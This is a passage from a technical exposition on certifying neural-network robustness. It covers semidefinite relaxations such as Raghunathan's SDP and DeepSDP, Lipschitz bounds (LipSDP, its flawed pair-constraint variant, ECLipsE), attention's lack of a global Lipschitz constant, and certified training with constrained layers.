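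For a network with one hidden layer, z = max(0, Wx), the worst case is the largest value of c·z subject to these constraints. Constant terms in the layers don't essentially change the problem. The vector c is the output weights of a wrong class minus those of the correct class, so a negative maximum rules out that class.

The formulation so far is exact. Its objective is linear, but it has one quadratic equation per neuron and one quadratic inequality per pixel, so it is still intractable in general.

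### Replacing numbers with vectors

The relaxation starts with the vector v = (1, x, z) and the matrix G = vvᵀ, which contains the product of every pair of entries of v. Because the first entry of v is 1, the first column of G contains x and z themselves. Every quadratic constraint on x and z is therefore a linear constraint on G. For a single neuron, the constraint z(z − x) = 0 means that the entry for z² equals the entry for xz.

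A matrix has the form vvᵀ, where the first entry of v is 1, exactly when it is positive semidefinite, has rank one and has 1 as its top-left entry. Only the rank condition is non-convex. Raghunathan and colleagues drop it, which leaves an SDP. Every allowed input still corresponds to a feasible matrix, so the SDP's maximum is at least as large as the original maximum.

As in the example of dividing three objects into two groups, dropping the rank condition replaces numbers with vectors. Any positive semidefinite matrix is a table of dot products. The number 1 becomes a unit vector e, the number x becomes a vector X, and z becomes a vector Z. The projections X·e and Z·e play the roles of the original numbers. The ReLU equation becomes Z·(Z − X) = 0, which places Z on the sphere that has the segment from the origin to X as a diameter. The highest point of this sphere in the direction of e gives

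Z·e ≤ ½(X·e + ‖X‖).

For a real input, X is a multiple of e, so ‖X‖ = |x| and the right-hand side is ½(x + |x|), which equals max(0, x). The relaxation is loose when X is longer than its projection on e. The input limits restrict this excess length by requiring ‖X‖² ≤ (l + u)(X·e) − lu.

### Comparison with linear programming

Earlier methods relaxed each ReLU, z = max(0, x), with linear inequalities. If the input x lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the graph of the ReLU lies on or below the chord from (l, 0) to (u, u), so a linear program (LP) can use this chord as an upper bound on z, together with the lower bounds z ≥ 0 and z ≥ x.

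For a single neuron with input x and output z, the LP is at least as tight as the SDP. When x ranges from −1 to 1, both give the upper bound z ≤ ½(x + 1). When x ranges from −1 to 3, the LP gives z ≤ 1.5 at x = 1, while the SDP gives the weaker bound z ≤ ½(1 + √5) ≈ 1.62.

The SDP gains its advantage when several neurons share inputs. Raghunathan and colleagues use the example of two neurons,

z₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂),

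and maximize z₁ + z₂. Let both inputs range from −1 to 1. The true maximum is 2. In the LP, each neuron's incoming sum ranges from −2 to 2, so the two chords give z₁ + z₂ ≤ x₁ + 2, which can be as large as 3. But the sums x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ cannot both be large in size, and the LP treats them as if they could.

The SDP partly accounts for this connection. By the parallelogram law, the squared lengths of X₁ + X₂ and X₁ − X₂ sum to 2‖X₁‖² + 2‖X₂‖², which is at most 4. The two lengths therefore sum to at most 2√2, and the bound on z₁ + z₂ is 1 + √2, or about 2.41. The relaxation attains this value when X₁ equals e and X₂ is a unit vector perpendicular to e, although these vectors correspond to no real input.

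They prove that the gap between the LP and SDP bounds can grow with the size of the network. Suppose W has m rows and d columns of random signs, each input ranges from −1 to 1, and the output is the sum of all m activations. At x = 0 each chord allows an activation of d/2, so the LP bound is at least md/2. For the SDP, let z be the vector of activations. Summing the ReLU equations gives ‖z‖² = z·Wx, so ‖z‖ is at most ‖Wx‖, which is at most √d times the largest singular value of W. These steps remain valid when the SDP replaces the numbers with vectors. The sum of the activations is at most √m‖z‖, and the largest singular value of such a matrix is typically close to √m + √d, so the SDP bound is typically at most about m√d + d√m. With 784 inputs and 784 neurons, the LP bound is at least 307,000 and the SDP bound is at most about 44,000.

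### Tests on handwritten digits

With several layers, the vector v contains the activations of every layer, and the constraints link each layer to the next. The relaxation also needs limits on the hidden activations to keep the corresponding vectors short. Raghunathan and colleagues computed these limits by interval arithmetic, which takes the worst value of each incoming signal separately. Without them, the relaxation certified fewer than 10% of the images.

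They tested the method on MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, and allowed each pixel's brightness to change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. They used three networks that had been trained to be robust using other methods. Two had a single hidden layer of 500 neurons, one trained to satisfy the earlier gradient certificate and the other an LP certificate. The third had hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons and had gone through adversarial training, which provides no certificate. They also attacked each network with *projected gradient descent*, which repeatedly follows the slope of the loss and moves the input back into the allowed set. The results for 1,000 test images were as follows.

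| | Gradient-certificate training | LP-certificate training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct under attack | 85% | 82% | 91% |
| Certified by the new SDP | 80% | 80% | 82% |
| Certified by the LP | 3% | 78% | 0% |
| Certified by the gradient method | 65% | 7% | does not apply |

The true worst-case accuracy lies between the first two rows. The gap between them is at most five percentage points for the first two networks and nine for the third. The nine-point gap could come from a loose relaxation, from attacks that the search missed, or from both. The images without a certificate were closer to failing. Under attack, the correct class led by an average of 1.2 on these images, compared with 4.5 on the certified ones.

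The LP does well only on the network trained for it. The LP treats a neuron exactly if it stays on, or stays off, for every allowed input, because the neuron is then linear over those inputs. On a typical image, only 20% of the hidden neurons in the LP-trained network can switch between on and off, compared with 75% in the network trained for the gradient certificate. The LP's result of 0% on the third network is partly due to interval arithmetic, which Raghunathan and colleagues used for both methods to make the comparison fair. An LP with tighter limits on the hidden neurons might have certified some images.

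The SDP took about 25 minutes per image and the LP about five. In concurrent work, Tjeng and Tedrake sped up exact verification, which searches over the on and off states of the neurons. They certified 70% of images on the first network, fewer than the SDP did, but 93% to 96% on convolutional counterparts of the other two networks. Standard solvers could not handle the SDP for networks that large.

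### A certificate for one neuron

The relaxation searches for the worst matrix G. One can also bound the worst case with multipliers, as in the S-lemma. Take a single neuron z = max(0, x) with inputs from −1 to 1. Its largest output is obviously 1, and the identity

1 − z = ½(1 − x²) + (zx − z²) + ½(x − z)² + ½(1 − z)²

proves it. Multiplying out the right-hand side shows that the identity holds for all numbers x and z. The first term is nonnegative because x² ≤ 1, the second is zero because z is the output of a ReLU, and the other two are squares. Hence z ≤ 1 for every allowed input.

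The certificate consists of two multipliers: ½ for the input constraint and 1 for the ReLU equation. Other multipliers can also give valid bounds. If both are 1, the identity

4/3 − z = (1 − x²) + (zx − z²) + (x − z/2)² + ¾(z − 2/3)²

proves that z ≤ 4/3. This bound is loose, but the proof is just as sound. The multiplier of an inequality has to be nonnegative, while the multiplier of an equation can have either sign because it multiplies zero.

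### DeepSDP

In *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints* (2019), Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas used an approach from control theory to turn this kind of proof into a general method called DeepSDP. The inequality φ(φ − kσ) ≤ 0, which described the motor in the S-lemma's original setting, also holds for a ReLU with input σ, output φ and k = 1. For the ReLU it holds with equality, which gives the ReLU equation φ(φ − σ) = 0.

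DeepSDP adds up three quadratic expressions in the input x and the activations z:

- an *input term*, which is nonnegative for every x in the uncertainty set;
- an *activation term*, which is nonnegative whenever z is the network's true response to x;
- an *output term*, which is positive exactly when the output breaks the required limit.

The limit holds if the sum is never positive for any x and z, including pairs that the network cannot produce. For an actual input in the uncertainty set, the first two terms are nonnegative, so the output term cannot be positive. In the one-neuron proof, the three terms are ½(1 − x²), zx − z² and z − 1, and their sum is −½(x − z)² − ½(z − 1)².

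Each expression corresponds to a symmetric matrix acting on the vector (x, z, 1). The sum of the expressions is never positive exactly when the sum of the three matrices has no positive eigenvalue. The entries of the summed matrix are affine in the multipliers, so the search for a proof is an SDP. For a deeper network, z contains the activations of all layers, and the condition is still a single matrix inequality.

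**The input term.** If the inputs form an ellipsoid with centre c and matrix P, the input term is

μ(1 − ‖P⁻¹(x − c)‖²), with μ ≥ 0.

An ellipsoid thus needs only one multiplier, whatever its dimension. (If the ellipsoid is flat, P has no inverse, but one can treat u as the input and absorb P into the first layer's weights.) A box needs one multiplier for each coordinate, and its input term is the sum of

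γᵢ(xᵢ − lᵢ)(uᵢ − xᵢ), with γᵢ ≥ 0.

For an MNIST image, this means 784 multipliers. Multiplying the limits on different coordinates together gives many more valid inequalities, but Fazlyab and colleagues found in numerical tests that these did not improve the bound.

The two-neuron example shows how the shape of the input set matters. If the inputs lie in the unit disc instead of the square, the true maximum of z₁ + z₂ is still 2. A multiplier of 1 on the disc and 1 on each ReLU equation now proves it exactly:

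2 − z₁ − z₂ = (1 − x₁² − x₂²) + z₁(x₁ + x₂ − z₁) + z₂(x₁ − x₂ − z₂) + ½(1 − x₁)² + ½(1 + x₁ − z₁ − z₂)² + ½x₂² + ½(x₂ − z₁ + z₂)².

For the square, the best multipliers are about 0.85 for x₁, 0.35 for x₂ and 0.71 for each ReLU equation, and they prove only that z₁ + z₂ ≤ 2.41.

**The activation term.** Each neuron contributes its ReLU equation and its two linear inequalities, with a multiplier for each. DeepSDP can also compare pairs of neurons. The slope of a ReLU is always between 0 and 1, so if two neurons receive inputs a and b and produce outputs p and q, then

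(p − q)² ≤ (p − q)(a − b).

The relaxation of Raghunathan and colleagues has no such constraint. In Fazlyab and colleagues' tests, constraining pairs within the same layer did not improve the bounds, but constraining pairs across layers helped considerably. In the two-neuron example on the square, the vectors that attain 2.41 already satisfy the pair constraint, so adding it leaves that value unchanged. Using every pair requires a lot of computation in larger networks, since 500 neurons already form nearly 125,000 pairs.

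If interval arithmetic shows that a neuron is on for every allowed input, then z = x, and the multiplier of z ≥ x can take either sign, which can tighten the bound. The same approach works for smooth activation functions such as the hyperbolic tangent, whose slope also lies between 0 and 1. These functions do not satisfy an exact quadratic equation, so Fazlyab and colleagues enclose their graphs between several pairs of straight lines.

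To bound a score c·y, where y is the network's output, the output term is set to c·y − d, and the solver minimizes the bound d while choosing the multipliers. To check a classification, c is chosen so that c·y is a wrong class's score minus the correct class's score, and a negative d rules out that wrong class.

DeepSDP can also search for a small ellipsoid that contains all possible outputs. The ellipsoid is the set of y with ‖Ay + b‖ ≤ 1, where A is positive definite. Its volume is proportional to 1/det A, so the objective is to minimize −log det A, which is convex. The output term ‖Ay + b‖² − 1 contains products of the unknown entries of A and b, but the Schur complement removes them, as it did for an uncertain quadratic constraint.

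This gives the smallest ellipsoid that the available multipliers can certify, which may be larger than the smallest one that contains the outputs. For the single neuron on inputs from −1 to 1, the outputs range from 0 to 1. With only the input constraint and the three ReLU constraints, the best certified ellipsoid is the interval from −1 to 1, which is twice as long. The proof is the identity

1 − z² = (1 − x²) + 2(zx − z²) + (x − z)².

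The separate linear bounds z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 1 describe the outputs exactly. Adding the constraint z(1 − z) ≥ 0, which comes from interval arithmetic, shrinks the ellipsoid to the same interval.

Output ellipsoids are useful when the inputs are random. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming*, start with an ellipsoid that contains the input with probability p. Any set that contains all the outputs from that ellipsoid must contain the network's output with probability at least p. The probability can be higher because inputs outside the ellipsoid can also produce outputs inside the set. For two Gaussian inputs and p = 95%, the ellipsoid has a radius of about 2.45 standard deviations. If only the mean and covariance are known, Chebyshev's inequality gives a radius of about 6.3.

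### Two sides of the same problem

The relaxation with vectors and the search for multipliers are dual problems. The one-neuron identity shows why. Replacing its numbers with vectors, and its products with dot products, gives

1 − Z·e = ½(1 − ‖X‖²) + Z·(X − Z) + ½‖X − Z‖² + ½‖e − Z‖².

The relaxation's constraints make the first term nonnegative and the second zero, and squared lengths are never negative. A certificate for the real neuron therefore also holds for the relaxed problem. In general, if both methods use the same constraints, no choice of multipliers can prove a bound below the relaxation's maximum.

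Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (*Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks*, 2025) describe DeepSDP as the dual of the SDP relaxation of the quadratic problem. The two optimal values are equal if both problems attain their optimum and the set of optimal multipliers is bounded. In the two-neuron example on the square, the vectors in the relaxation attain 1 + √2, and the multipliers in DeepSDP show that no feasible vectors can exceed this value. When DeepSDP includes the pair constraints, its dual is the relaxation of Raghunathan and colleagues plus those constraints, so its bound can be tighter than theirs.

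The multipliers are the certificate, and checking them takes only one eigenvalue computation. A solver that stops early may still have found valid multipliers, although their bound will be looser than the best one. Raghunathan and colleagues' formula for the gradient certificate adds a correction for any positive eigenvalue, so every choice of dual variables gives a valid bound.

The bound is exact if an optimal matrix G has rank one, because G then represents a real input. For the disc, the optimal vectors are X₁ = e, X₂ = 0 and Z₁ = Z₂ = e. They all lie along one line, so G has rank one, and their projections on e give the worst input, (1, 0). For the square, X₁ and X₂ are perpendicular, so G has rank two and does not represent a real input.

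### Why exactness is lost

The S-lemma is guaranteed to be exact only for a single constraint. Even one neuron involves an input constraint, an equation and two linear inequalities, so some true bounds may have no proof by multipliers.

Even for one neuron, the semidefinite relaxation can give a looser bound than the LP. Let the input x range from −1 to 3, let the output be z = max(x, 0), and let the damage be z − ¾x. The damage is largest at both ends of the range, where it equals ¾. The relaxation allows a vector X with projection ½ and length 2. The matching Z has projection ½(½ + 2) = 1.25, so the damage is 1.25 − 0.375 = 0.875. No multipliers for the input constraint and the three ReLU constraints can therefore prove a bound below 0.875. The LP gives exactly ¾ because it includes the chord constraint z ≤ ¾(x + 1).

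The relaxation can still be exact in particular cases, as with the disc. *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (2020) shows that it is exact under mild assumptions for one hidden layer and a least-squares version of the attack problem, but usually conservative for several layers.

### DeepSDP's numerical tests

Fazlyab and colleagues compared DeepSDP with an LP, the relaxation of Raghunathan and colleagues, and an exact method based on mixed-integer programming. They used networks with random weights, ten inputs and one output, and let each input range from 0.8 to 1.2. The upper bounds on the output, averaged over 100 networks for each depth, were as follows:

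| Hidden layers | Exact maximum | DeepSDP | 2018 relaxation | LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.13 | 1.81 |
| 2 | 2.04 | 2.52 | 2.74 | 7.62 |
| 3 | no result | 11.08 | 12.21 | 50.60 |
| 4 | no result | 47.74 | 54.15 | 368.65 |
| 5 | no result | 218.8 | 266.3 | 3,004.9 |

With one hidden layer, the average DeepSDP bound is about 5% above the average exact maximum. With two layers, it is 24% above, while the LP bound is almost four times the exact value. The exact method took 0.04 seconds for one layer and 26 seconds for two. Fazlyab and colleagues report no exact results for deeper networks, so beyond two layers the table shows only which upper bound is lower. The rise from 11 to 219 could come from larger outputs, looser bounds or both. Random networks may also behave differently from trained ones.

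DeepSDP's advantage over the 2018 relaxation grows with depth, and with five layers the older bound is 22% higher. The running times were similar, at 165 seconds for DeepSDP and 208 for the 2018 relaxation with five layers. Fazlyab and colleagues also tested networks with two inputs, two outputs and up to four layers of 100 neurons, sampling the inputs densely and drawing the resulting outputs inside the certified regions. DeepSDP's regions again fitted the outputs more closely, especially for the deeper networks.

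Fazlyab and colleagues also applied DeepSDP to a problem from control theory. A common type of controller solves an optimization problem at every time step to choose its next action. A neural network can imitate it with much less computation, but the controller's guarantees do not automatically hold for the network. They trained a network with hidden layers of 32 and 16 neurons to control an unstable system with two state variables, and added two ReLU layers that keep its commands within the permitted range. They then used DeepSDP to bound where the system could be after one step, and found that if both variables start between −0.65 and 0.65, they stay in that range after that step and every later one. The system's own limits on these variables were −5 and 5. This was the largest square they could certify, but the controller may also work well outside it.

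## Lipschitz bounds, and training networks to satisfy them, since 2018

The 2018 relaxation of Raghunathan and colleagues took about 25 minutes to certify one image and required solving a new semidefinite program (SDP) for each image. A bound on a network's global Lipschitz constant has to be computed only once per network. After that, certifying an input takes no more computation than running the network on it.

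Let L be a bound on the Lipschitz constant of the vector of class scores. The difference between two scores is the dot product of this vector with another whose only nonzero entries are 1 and −1, and which therefore has length √2. An input change δ alters the difference by at most √2·L‖δ‖, so the predicted class cannot change if

‖δ‖ < m/(√2·L),

where m is the lead of the highest score over the next one. The weakness of this approach is that L must hold for every possible input, including those that look nothing like an image.

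### The product of layer norms

The *spectral norm* ‖W‖ of a matrix W is its largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector. The ReLU never moves two numbers further apart. A change in the input to a ReLU network therefore grows by at most the product of the layers' spectral norms, so this product is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant.

The product of the layers' norms can be a very loose bound, because the next layer may shrink the change that one layer stretches most. Suppose one layer doubles the first entry of a vector and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Both have norm 2, so the bound is 4, but the two layers together never lengthen a change. Ten such pairs have a bound of about a million and a true constant of 1.

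### LipSDP

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, replaced the product with an SDP called LipSDP. LipSDP uses the same kind of quadratic constraint on activations as DeepSDP, but applies it to a pair of inputs instead of one.

Take a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = V·max(0, Wx + b), and two inputs that differ by δ. Let h be the resulting difference in the hidden activations. The input to neuron i changes by (Wδ)ᵢ, and since the slope of a ReLU lies between 0 and 1, the output changes by some fraction of that amount, between none and all of it. This property, known as *slope restriction*, is the quadratic inequality

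hᵢ((Wδ)ᵢ − hᵢ) ≥ 0.

The bias b has dropped out because it is the same for both inputs.

The output changes by Vh. To prove that its length is at most √ρ‖δ‖, it is enough to find multipliers tᵢ ≥ 0 such that

ρ‖δ‖² − ‖Vh‖² − 2t₁h₁((Wδ)₁ − h₁) − … − 2tₙhₙ((Wδ)ₙ − hₙ) ≥ 0

for all vectors δ and h, whether or not the network can produce them. For a real pair of inputs, the subtracted terms are nonnegative, so ‖Vh‖² cannot exceed ρ‖δ‖². With the multipliers on the diagonal of a matrix T, the condition becomes

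[ρI, −WᵀT; −TW, 2T − VᵀV] is positive semidefinite.

This matrix is affine in ρ and T, so minimizing ρ is an SDP, and √ρ is the Lipschitz bound. For deeper networks, h contains the changes in all hidden layers, and the matrix gains a block for each layer. Like DeepSDP, LipSDP handles activation functions such as the hyperbolic tangent.

LipSDP is never worse than the layer product here, because setting every multiplier to ‖V‖² satisfies the condition with √ρ = ‖V‖‖W‖, and the solver can only improve on that. Fazlyab and colleagues offer LipSDP-Neuron, which has one multiplier per neuron, and LipSDP-Layer, which has one per layer and takes less computation. For the two layers that double and halve, the layer product is 4, LipSDP-Layer gives 2.125, and LipSDP-Neuron gives the true value of 1.

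### Two networks with the same hidden layer

Consider a network with one input x and two hidden neurons, max(0, x) and max(0, −x). The network can output their sum, |x|, or their difference, x, and both functions have a Lipschitz constant of 1. In either case, each of the two layers has norm √2, so the product of the layer norms is 2.

For the sum, LipSDP finds the true value. With both multipliers equal to 1, the proof is the identity

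δ² − (h₁ + h₂)² = 2h₁(δ − h₁) + 2h₂(−δ − h₂) + (δ − h₁ + h₂)².

Slope restriction makes the first two terms on the right nonnegative, and the last is a square, so the output changes by at most |δ|.

For the difference, the best multipliers are both 2, and they prove only that the output changes by at most 2|δ|:

4δ² − (h₁ − h₂)² = 4h₁(δ − h₁) + 4h₂(−δ − h₂) + (2δ − h₁ + h₂)² + 2(h₁ + h₂)².

No multipliers can do better, because h₁ = δ and h₂ = −δ satisfy both slope restrictions and give h₁ − h₂ = 2δ.

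LipSDP treats the slopes of the two neurons, s₁ and s₂, as independent numbers between 0 and 1. Under this assumption, the slope of the sum, s₁ − s₂, still lies between −1 and 1, but the slope of the difference, s₁ + s₂, can be as large as 2. In the real network, one neuron is on exactly when the other is off, so s₁ + s₂ is always 1.

This on-off pattern depends on the biases, which LipSDP leaves out. If both neurons have a bias of 1, the difference becomes max(0, x + 1) − max(0, 1 − x), which has a slope of 2 for x between −1 and 1. So 2 is the smallest bound that holds for these weights with every choice of biases.

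### LipSDP in practice

LipSDP-Neuron took 5 seconds on a network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons, and 735 seconds when the layer had 3,000. Fazlyab and colleagues also bounded a network with 500 layers of 100 neurons in about 12 minutes, by splitting it into parts of five layers each and multiplying the bounds of the parts. This brings back some of the looseness that comes from multiplying the bounds of individual layers.

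On networks trained to recognize MNIST digits, LipSDP's bounds were lower than those of the other methods tested. They were also close to the spectral norm of the product of all the weight matrices. Fazlyab and colleagues call this norm a lower bound on the true constant and conclude that LipSDP almost attains the true value, but for ReLU networks the norm can exceed the true constant. It is the network's slope when every neuron is on, and there may be no such input. In the network whose output is x, for example, the product VW equals 2, although the true constant is 1. The comparison does show that LipSDP came close to the lowest bound it can give, since h = Wδ always satisfies slope restriction and so no choice of multipliers can give a bound below ‖VW‖.

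In the tests, networks trained to resist attacks also had smaller Lipschitz bounds than ordinary networks. As Fazlyab and colleagues increased the size of the changes used in training, both the bound and the test accuracy fell.

### A valid computation with a false theorem

The 2019 paper had a third variant, LipSDP-Network, which it presented as the most accurate. It added constraints on pairs of neurons. DeepSDP's pair constraint, (p − q)² ≤ (p − q)(a − b), is sound because (a, p) and (b, q) are two points on the same graph. LipSDP-Network assumed that the same inequality holds for changes. If the inputs of neurons i and j change by aᵢ and aⱼ, and their outputs by hᵢ and hⱼ, it required

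(hᵢ − hⱼ)² ≤ (hᵢ − hⱼ)(aᵢ − aⱼ).

*Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (Pauli, Koch and colleagues, 2020) gave a counterexample in which the input of one ReLU rises from −1.5 to 0 and that of another rises from 0 to 1. The input changes are 1.5 and 1, and the output changes are 0 and 1, so the left-hand side is 1 and the right-hand side is −0.5.

The mistake is in a lemma whose proof measures each neuron's change from its own starting point. This shifts the graph of the activation function by a different amount for each neuron. The shifted graphs therefore differ, but the next step of the proof requires them to be identical.

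The consequences can be severe. Pauli and colleagues built a network with two hyperbolic-tangent neurons,

f(x) = tanh(1 − x) − tanh(−1 − x) − 0.5,

which resembles a cosine and has a slope of about 0.93 at x = −1. Both neurons' inputs always change by the same amount, so the false inequality reduces to (h₁ − h₂)² ≤ 0. This would mean that the output never changes, and LipSDP-Network accepts any positive number, however small, as a Lipschitz bound.

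The error in this example is in the theorem that turns the matrix inequality into a guarantee, not in the solver. The multipliers exist, and recomputing the eigenvalues would confirm that the inequality holds, so checking the certificate cannot reveal the error. Sampling can, because a single pair of inputs disproves the bound if the ratio of output change to input change exceeds it.

Pauli and colleagues fix the error by allowing only a diagonal T, which removes the pair constraints. LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer already use a diagonal T, so they remain valid. However, the 2026 review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* still describes LipSDP using the set of multipliers from the faulty lemma.

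### Working through the network layer by layer

LipSDP's matrix is mostly zeros, because the activations in each layer interact directly only with those in adjacent layers. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) uses this pattern to split the large matrix constraint into an equivalent set of smaller ones. This gives the same bound faster, and the speedup grows with the network's depth.

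*ECLipsE* (2024) goes further and handles one layer at a time. At each layer it computes an ellipsoid that contains every possible change in the activations, then passes this ellipsoid on to the next layer. For the first layer, let Λ be a diagonal matrix of nonnegative multipliers. Slope restriction gives

‖δ‖² ≥ ‖δ‖² − h·Λ(Wδ − h).

For a given h, the right-hand side is smallest at δ = ½WᵀΛh, where it equals h·Mh with

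M = Λ − ¼ΛWWᵀΛ.

Every possible h therefore satisfies h·Mh ≤ ‖δ‖², which describes an ellipsoid if M is positive definite. The calculation for the next layer is the same, with M in place of the identity matrix. At the output, L² is the largest eigenvalue of VM⁻¹Vᵀ, where M comes from the last hidden layer.

For the network whose output is x, the best choice is Λ = I. When |δ| = 1, the ellipse then has half-width √2 in the direction (1, −1) and half-width 1 in the direction (1, 1). The output h₁ − h₂ can reach √2 times the first half-width, or √2 · √2 = 2, as in LipSDP.

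For a network with 100 hidden layers of 100 neurons each, LipSDP's matrix has more than 10,000 rows. The layer-by-layer method instead solves about 100 problems with some 200 rows each, so its computation grows in proportion to depth. It chooses each layer's multipliers by considering only one layer ahead, so its bound is valid but can be looser than a bound computed by choosing all the multipliers together. A faster version, ECLipsE-Fast, replaces the small SDPs with explicit formulas. According to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), its running time and memory use hardly depend on depth in practice. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) nevertheless concludes that methods based on LipSDP generally scale much less well than the layer product.

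### Local bounds

*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) combines this layer-by-layer approach with information about where the input lies. Suppose the input stays within distance r of some centre. Before choosing the multipliers for a layer, the method runs the network on the centre and bounds how far each neuron's input can move from its value there. For a neuron with incoming weights w, this distance is at most r√(w·M⁻¹w), where M describes the previous layer's ellipsoid.

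The resulting interval narrows the range of possible slopes. A ReLU that stays on has a slope of exactly 1, and one that stays off has a slope of 0. If the input to a hyperbolic tangent stays between 1 and 2, its slope lies between 0.07 and 0.42 instead of between 0 and 1. These narrower ranges give a tighter ellipsoid, which gives tighter intervals in the next layer.

For the network whose output is x, the local Lipschitz bound is exactly 1 on inputs within 0.5 of x = 1, because the neuron max(0, x) is always on there and max(0, −x) is always off. On inputs within 0.5 of x = 0.25, the bound returns to 2, because that interval includes 0 and both neurons can switch.

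Xu and Sivaranjani report speedups of several orders of magnitude over traditional SDP methods, and local bounds far below the global ones. In very small regions, their bounds approach the norm of the network's derivative at the region's centre, which no valid bound can fall below. If numerical errors in the solver produce multipliers that fail the matrix inequality, the method falls back on a variant that needs less computation and, as a last resort, on one with an explicit formula. Unlike a global bound, a local one requires a new calculation for each input.

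### Why attention has no global Lipschitz constant

All these methods assume that the slopes of the activation function lie in a fixed range. The attention layers of transformers, the networks behind current language models, do not satisfy this assumption. Such a layer takes a sequence of vectors, called tokens, as input. In standard dot-product self-attention, the layer scores each pair of tokens by taking the dot product of a linear function of one and a linear function of the other. The softmax function turns each token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output for that token is the weighted average of linear functions of all tokens.

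Suppose there are three tokens, each a single number, with values x, s and −s, and let all the weight matrices equal 1. The output for the token x is

(x·e^(x²) + s·e^(xs) − s·e^(−xs)) / (e^(x²) + e^(xs) + e^(−xs)).

At x = 0 all three tokens have equal weight, and the slope of this expression with respect to x is (1 + 2s²)/3, which is 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100. The slope contains s² because a small increase in x shifts weight from −s to s at a rate proportional to s, and the values being averaged are also of size s. The slope therefore grows without limit as s increases, so no Lipschitz constant is large enough for every s. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves the general result for every p-norm.

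The difficulty comes from multiplying the input by itself before the softmax and by the attention weights afterwards. The softmax itself does not cause it, since Fazlyab and colleagues show that the softmax satisfies a quadratic constraint like the one for ReLUs.

If the tokens stay within a bounded region, attention's slope is bounded too. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) gives a local bound of this kind. In the example with three tokens, any such bound must grow at least as fast as the square of the tokens' size. Other researchers have replaced the dot product with a negative squared distance, which makes attention Lipschitz, but the bound worsens for longer sequences. In the October 2026 tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues say they know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

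### Training and certifying together

In the truss problem, the bar volumes enter the matrix inequality affinely, so solving one SDP gives both the design and the proof that it is safe. In LipSDP's matrix, the weights W multiply the multipliers T, so the inequality is not affine in both together. It is affine in T when the weights are fixed, and Pauli and colleagues use the Schur complement to make it affine in the weights when T is fixed.

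The set of weights that satisfy a Lipschitz bound can be nonconvex, so no reformulation in terms of the same weights can remove this difficulty exactly. For example, the network f(x) = v·max(0, wx) has Lipschitz constant |vw|. The bound |vw| ≤ 1 holds for w = 4 and v = 1/4, and also for w = 1/4 and v = 4. Halfway between them, both weights are 2.125 and the constant is about 4.5. Fixing the multiplier at 1 gives the condition w² + v² ≤ 2, which is convex but excludes the first two pairs of weights, even though they satisfy the bound.

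The training loss is also non-convex in the weights of a network with a hidden layer, so training may stop at a local optimum. As in engineering design, this reduces performance but not safety, because certifying the finished weights is still a convex problem. For networks with one hidden layer, *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks* (2026) aims to solve the non-convex joint problem through convex optimization.

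Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang trained the weights and the certificate together in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*. Their certificate for one hidden layer is a global Lipschitz bound for input changes measured by the largest change to any pixel. Up to a constant factor, it is the maximum of the trace of MG, where M is an n-by-n matrix computed from the weights and G is any positive semidefinite matrix with diagonal entries of at most 1. For any vector c, this maximum is no larger than

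(sum of the positive entries of c) + n·max(0, λ),

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of M − diag(c). They added this expression to the training loss and ran gradient descent on the weights and c at the same time. Since every c gives a valid bound, training never has to solve an SDP to the end, and each step needs only a largest eigenvalue and its eigenvector.

On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, the network's own certificate guarantees an error rate of at most 35% under attack. The later relaxation lowered this bound to 20% for the same network, so at least 15 percentage points of the original bound came from the looseness of the certificate rather than the network's vulnerability to attack.

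Pauli and colleagues train a network by alternating between two copies of its weights. They update one copy by following the gradient of the training loss. They find the other by solving a semidefinite program (SDP) that keeps it within a chosen Lipschitz bound and close to the first. A penalty pulls the two copies together. The second copy satisfies the bound after every round, so the guarantee applies to that copy. The method works for several hidden layers, but every round requires solving an SDP, and the multipliers stay fixed, which excludes some networks that satisfy the bound. Updating the multipliers as well excludes fewer of these networks but takes longer.

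### Layers that satisfy the inequality by construction

A more scalable approach is to parameterize the layers so that the Lipschitz bound holds for any values of the trainable parameters. Ordinary gradient descent can then adjust the parameters without constraints. Most such networks consist of layers with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, called *1-Lipschitz* layers.

One way is to make every weight matrix orthogonal, so that it preserves length. For any square matrix θ, let A = θ − θᵀ. The Cayley transform

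Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹

is then always orthogonal. Since Aᵀ = −A, transposing turns I − A into I + A, and all the factors cancel in QᵀQ.

Orthogonal matrices make the layer product as tight as it can be, but the ReLUs between them still limit which functions the network can represent. The two-neuron network above, with one hidden layer, can represent only |x|/2 when both norms are at most 1, because its layer product for |x| is 2. Brau and colleagues describe a proof that stacks of norm-limited ReLU layers cannot represent the absolute value without shrinking its slopes. Some networks avoid this by using a different activation function, such as one that sorts its inputs.

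The SLL layer, which Araujo and colleagues introduced in 2023, keeps the ReLU and builds slope restriction into the formula instead. It computes

x − 2θD⁻¹·max(0, θᵀx + b),

where D is a diagonal matrix whose entry Dᵢ is the sum of the absolute values in row i of θᵀθ. Let δ be a change in x, h the change in the activations, and g = D⁻¹h. The squared length of the output change is

‖δ‖² − 4g·(θᵀδ) + 4g·(θᵀθ)g.

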